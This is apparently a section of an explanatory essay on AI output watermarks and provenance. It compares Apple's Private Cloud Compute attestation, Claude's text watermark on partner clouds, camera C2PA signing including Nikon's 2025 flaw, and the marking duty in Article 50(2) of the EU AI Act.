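Apple describes its main photo editing features as using cloud models. The new Image Playground model runs on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of protected servers. Apple says Spatial Reframing, which changes the viewpoint of a photo, uses an adapter on its cloud image model. *Models on Device* instead presents Apple's photo editing as local processing with a watermark built into the system, which would make it similar to Paint. Apple doesn't specify where the other Photos tools run, or whether the server or the phone adds the watermark.

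If the server adds the mark before sending the picture, the phone's owner never has the model or an unmarked copy. If the phone adds it afterwards, that step runs on hardware the owner physically controls. Removing the mark would probably still be harder than in Paint, because Apple controls an iPhone's start-up software much more tightly than Microsoft controls a laptop's. Apple has published no evidence that would let an outsider measure how much harder.

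### What Private Cloud Compute's attestation covers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is one of the largest consumer services to use the same hardware as most of the prototypes. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would run in another company's data centres for the first time, on Google Cloud. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists three layers of protection: NVIDIA's confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs, Intel TDX on the processors, and Google's Titan chip as the root of trust. Google Cloud says Titan helps verify the boot process and the hardware platform, while the Intel and NVIDIA features protect data as the model runs. NVIDIA confirms that its GPUs now handle some of Apple's requests.

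Since Apple introduced the service in 2024, the user's device has checked a server's attestation before sending it a request. The device accepts only servers running software that Apple has listed in a public log, and researchers can inspect that software. Outsiders can therefore check much more than they can with an ordinary cloud service.

Apple designed these checks to prove that it doesn't store users' personal data and that nobody, including Apple, can see it. Checking the model's identity would take more evidence. NVIDIA's GPU report leaves out the weights, so that evidence would have to come from the processor's side. A user would also need a published hash to compare with, and a signed record like PAL*M's to link the model to the picture or text they received.

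Apple uses the same base model with different adapters for different jobs, so a hash of the base model alone wouldn't show which adapter was used to produce a picture. The verifier would need hashes of both the base model and the adapter.

The Google Cloud servers also bring back the problem of physical access. TEE.fail forged Intel attestation reports, and Intel's TDX is one of the three layers on these servers. An attacker might have to get past Titan as well, depending on how Apple combines the evidence. Apple's customers also have to trust Google not to open the machines.

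Apple (2026) also published a report by the auditor Ernst & Young on the system that prepares servers for Private Cloud Compute. Ernst & Young examined Apple's claims about its controls over security, confidentiality and processing integrity from May 2025 to April 2026. An audit can cover things that a chip can't measure, such as who may approve a new server. But it describes a company's procedures over a year and doesn't identify the model that produced a particular answer. The period this audit covered also ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

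### Claude's watermark on other companies' clouds

Customers of a commercial language model are in a weaker position than Paint's users because they never have the weights. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says Claude's text is watermarked with a version of SynthID's method. The watermark contains no information about the user. Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company can't yet reliably limit it to Europe, where the law requires it.

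The watermark also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that marking happens "at the model level", so the text carries the mark whichever product it comes from. In practice, this must mean that every official service runs the watermarking step, because the method changes how the software picks words and doesn't put the mark in the weights.

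Anthropic warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, may not carry the watermark reliably if the customer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p from its default. Lowering these settings weakens any SynthID watermark, but the warning also covers raising them, so the cause may be in how the serving software handles custom settings. An ordinary customer can weaken this watermark without changing anything on the server. Anthropic gives no such warning for its newer models.

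When a partner owns the machines, Anthropic has to trust that partner or use hardware that blocks the partner's access. Anthropic's two accounts of the watermark mention neither a TEE nor attestation. Its white paper with Pattern Labs describes a design in which a TEE protects the weights on someone else's server, but it doesn't show that Claude's watermark runs inside one.

A cloud company has little reason to remove the SynthID watermark, because the watermark barely slows the model and a partner caught tampering would risk a valuable contract. Customers who rewrite the text after receiving it are a larger threat, and no hardware on the server can prevent that.

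The incentives are different for model identity, because a reseller can save money by substituting a smaller model for the one it sold. The watermark doesn't protect customers from this, since Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 both produce marked text, and a positive result means only that Claude was probably involved. Most customers also couldn't run the test, because Anthropic offers text detection only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, and to businesses that need it to meet their own legal duties.

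The table compares the products by who has physical control.

| Product | Where the model runs | Who controls the hardware | What keeps the watermark in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Paint | NPU in a laptop | The customer | Ordinary code that returns no picture if marking fails |
| Microsoft Photos, local features | NPU in a laptop | The customer | Ordinary code that continues if marking fails |
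| Apple Image Playground | Private Cloud Compute | Apple, or Google on Google Cloud | The customer has no access to the model; TEEs protect the Google Cloud servers |
| Claude through a cloud partner | Cloud servers | Usually the cloud company | The customer has no access to the model; Anthropic describes no hardware protection for the mark |

### Signing real photographs

Camera makers mark real pictures rather than AI ones. The camera signs each picture as it takes it, using a private key that its hardware protects. An AI picture can then arouse suspicion even without a watermark, because it lacks a camera's signature. Google's Pixel 10 phones, for example, keep the keys for their C2PA records in a security chip.

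A signing key inside a camera's security chip is much harder to copy than one that ordinary software can read, and the manufacturer can certify that it belongs to a genuine camera. Signatures made with such a key are an exception to the argument in *Models on Device* that a signature made on a user's own device would have no credibility with other people. The argument is right for keys that ordinary software can read.

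Protecting the key isn't enough, as Nikon found in 2025. In August, the company released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign C2PA records. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines a new shot with a picture already on the memory card. The older picture could come from a camera that didn't sign its files. If the new shot was almost black, the result looked just like the older picture but carried a valid Nikon signature. Nikon suspended its authenticity service in September and revoked the certificates.

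The camera's firmware signed a false statement because it didn't check where part of the picture came from, so the attack didn't require anyone to open the camera or extract its key. A program that signs an AI model's answers would have the same flaw if it accepted the model's hash from the host. PAL*M avoids this by computing the hashes itself.

Nikon revoked the certificates, which stopped people from relying on the forged signatures but also affected honest photographers. Even a camera without this flaw can sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI picture. The signature proves that light reached the sensor, so viewers still have to judge what was in front of the camera. A missing signature proves even less, because most cameras and phones don't sign their files.

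### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act is a large part of why companies are adding these marks now. It requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, with allowance for cost and the type of content. There are exceptions, including for systems that only help with standard editing.

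The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *Models on Device*, systems already on the market had until 2 December.

Article 50(2) doesn't require any particular technique. The Act's introductory text gives watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints as examples. **The article doesn't require a TEE, attestation or any other hardware protection.** It also doesn't require providers to identify the exact model or give each picture its own number, so Microsoft's GUIDs go further than the law in one respect. The article would oblige Microsoft to use hardware to protect Watermarker.dll from the laptop's owner only if a regulator decided that "robust" marking had to include this.

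A voluntary code of practice gives providers more detailed commitments. About 190 signatories, including Anthropic, had joined by the time Anthropic described its watermark in August. Anthropic says it has committed under the code to marking text from new models from the day they launch, attaching C2PA records to files where the product supports them, and letting approved organisations check text for the mark. These commitments concern software and access, and a company can meet them on servers without a TEE.

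These rules are harder to apply to open models. The Act exempts many AI systems with free and open-source licences from its other rules but not from Article 50, so a company that builds an image generator from an open model has to mark the pictures. But the duty falls on the provider of the system, not on a private user who downloads the weights and runs them without the watermarking code. A provider can make the mark harder to avoid by putting it in the weights, though in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning on web text removed most of it.
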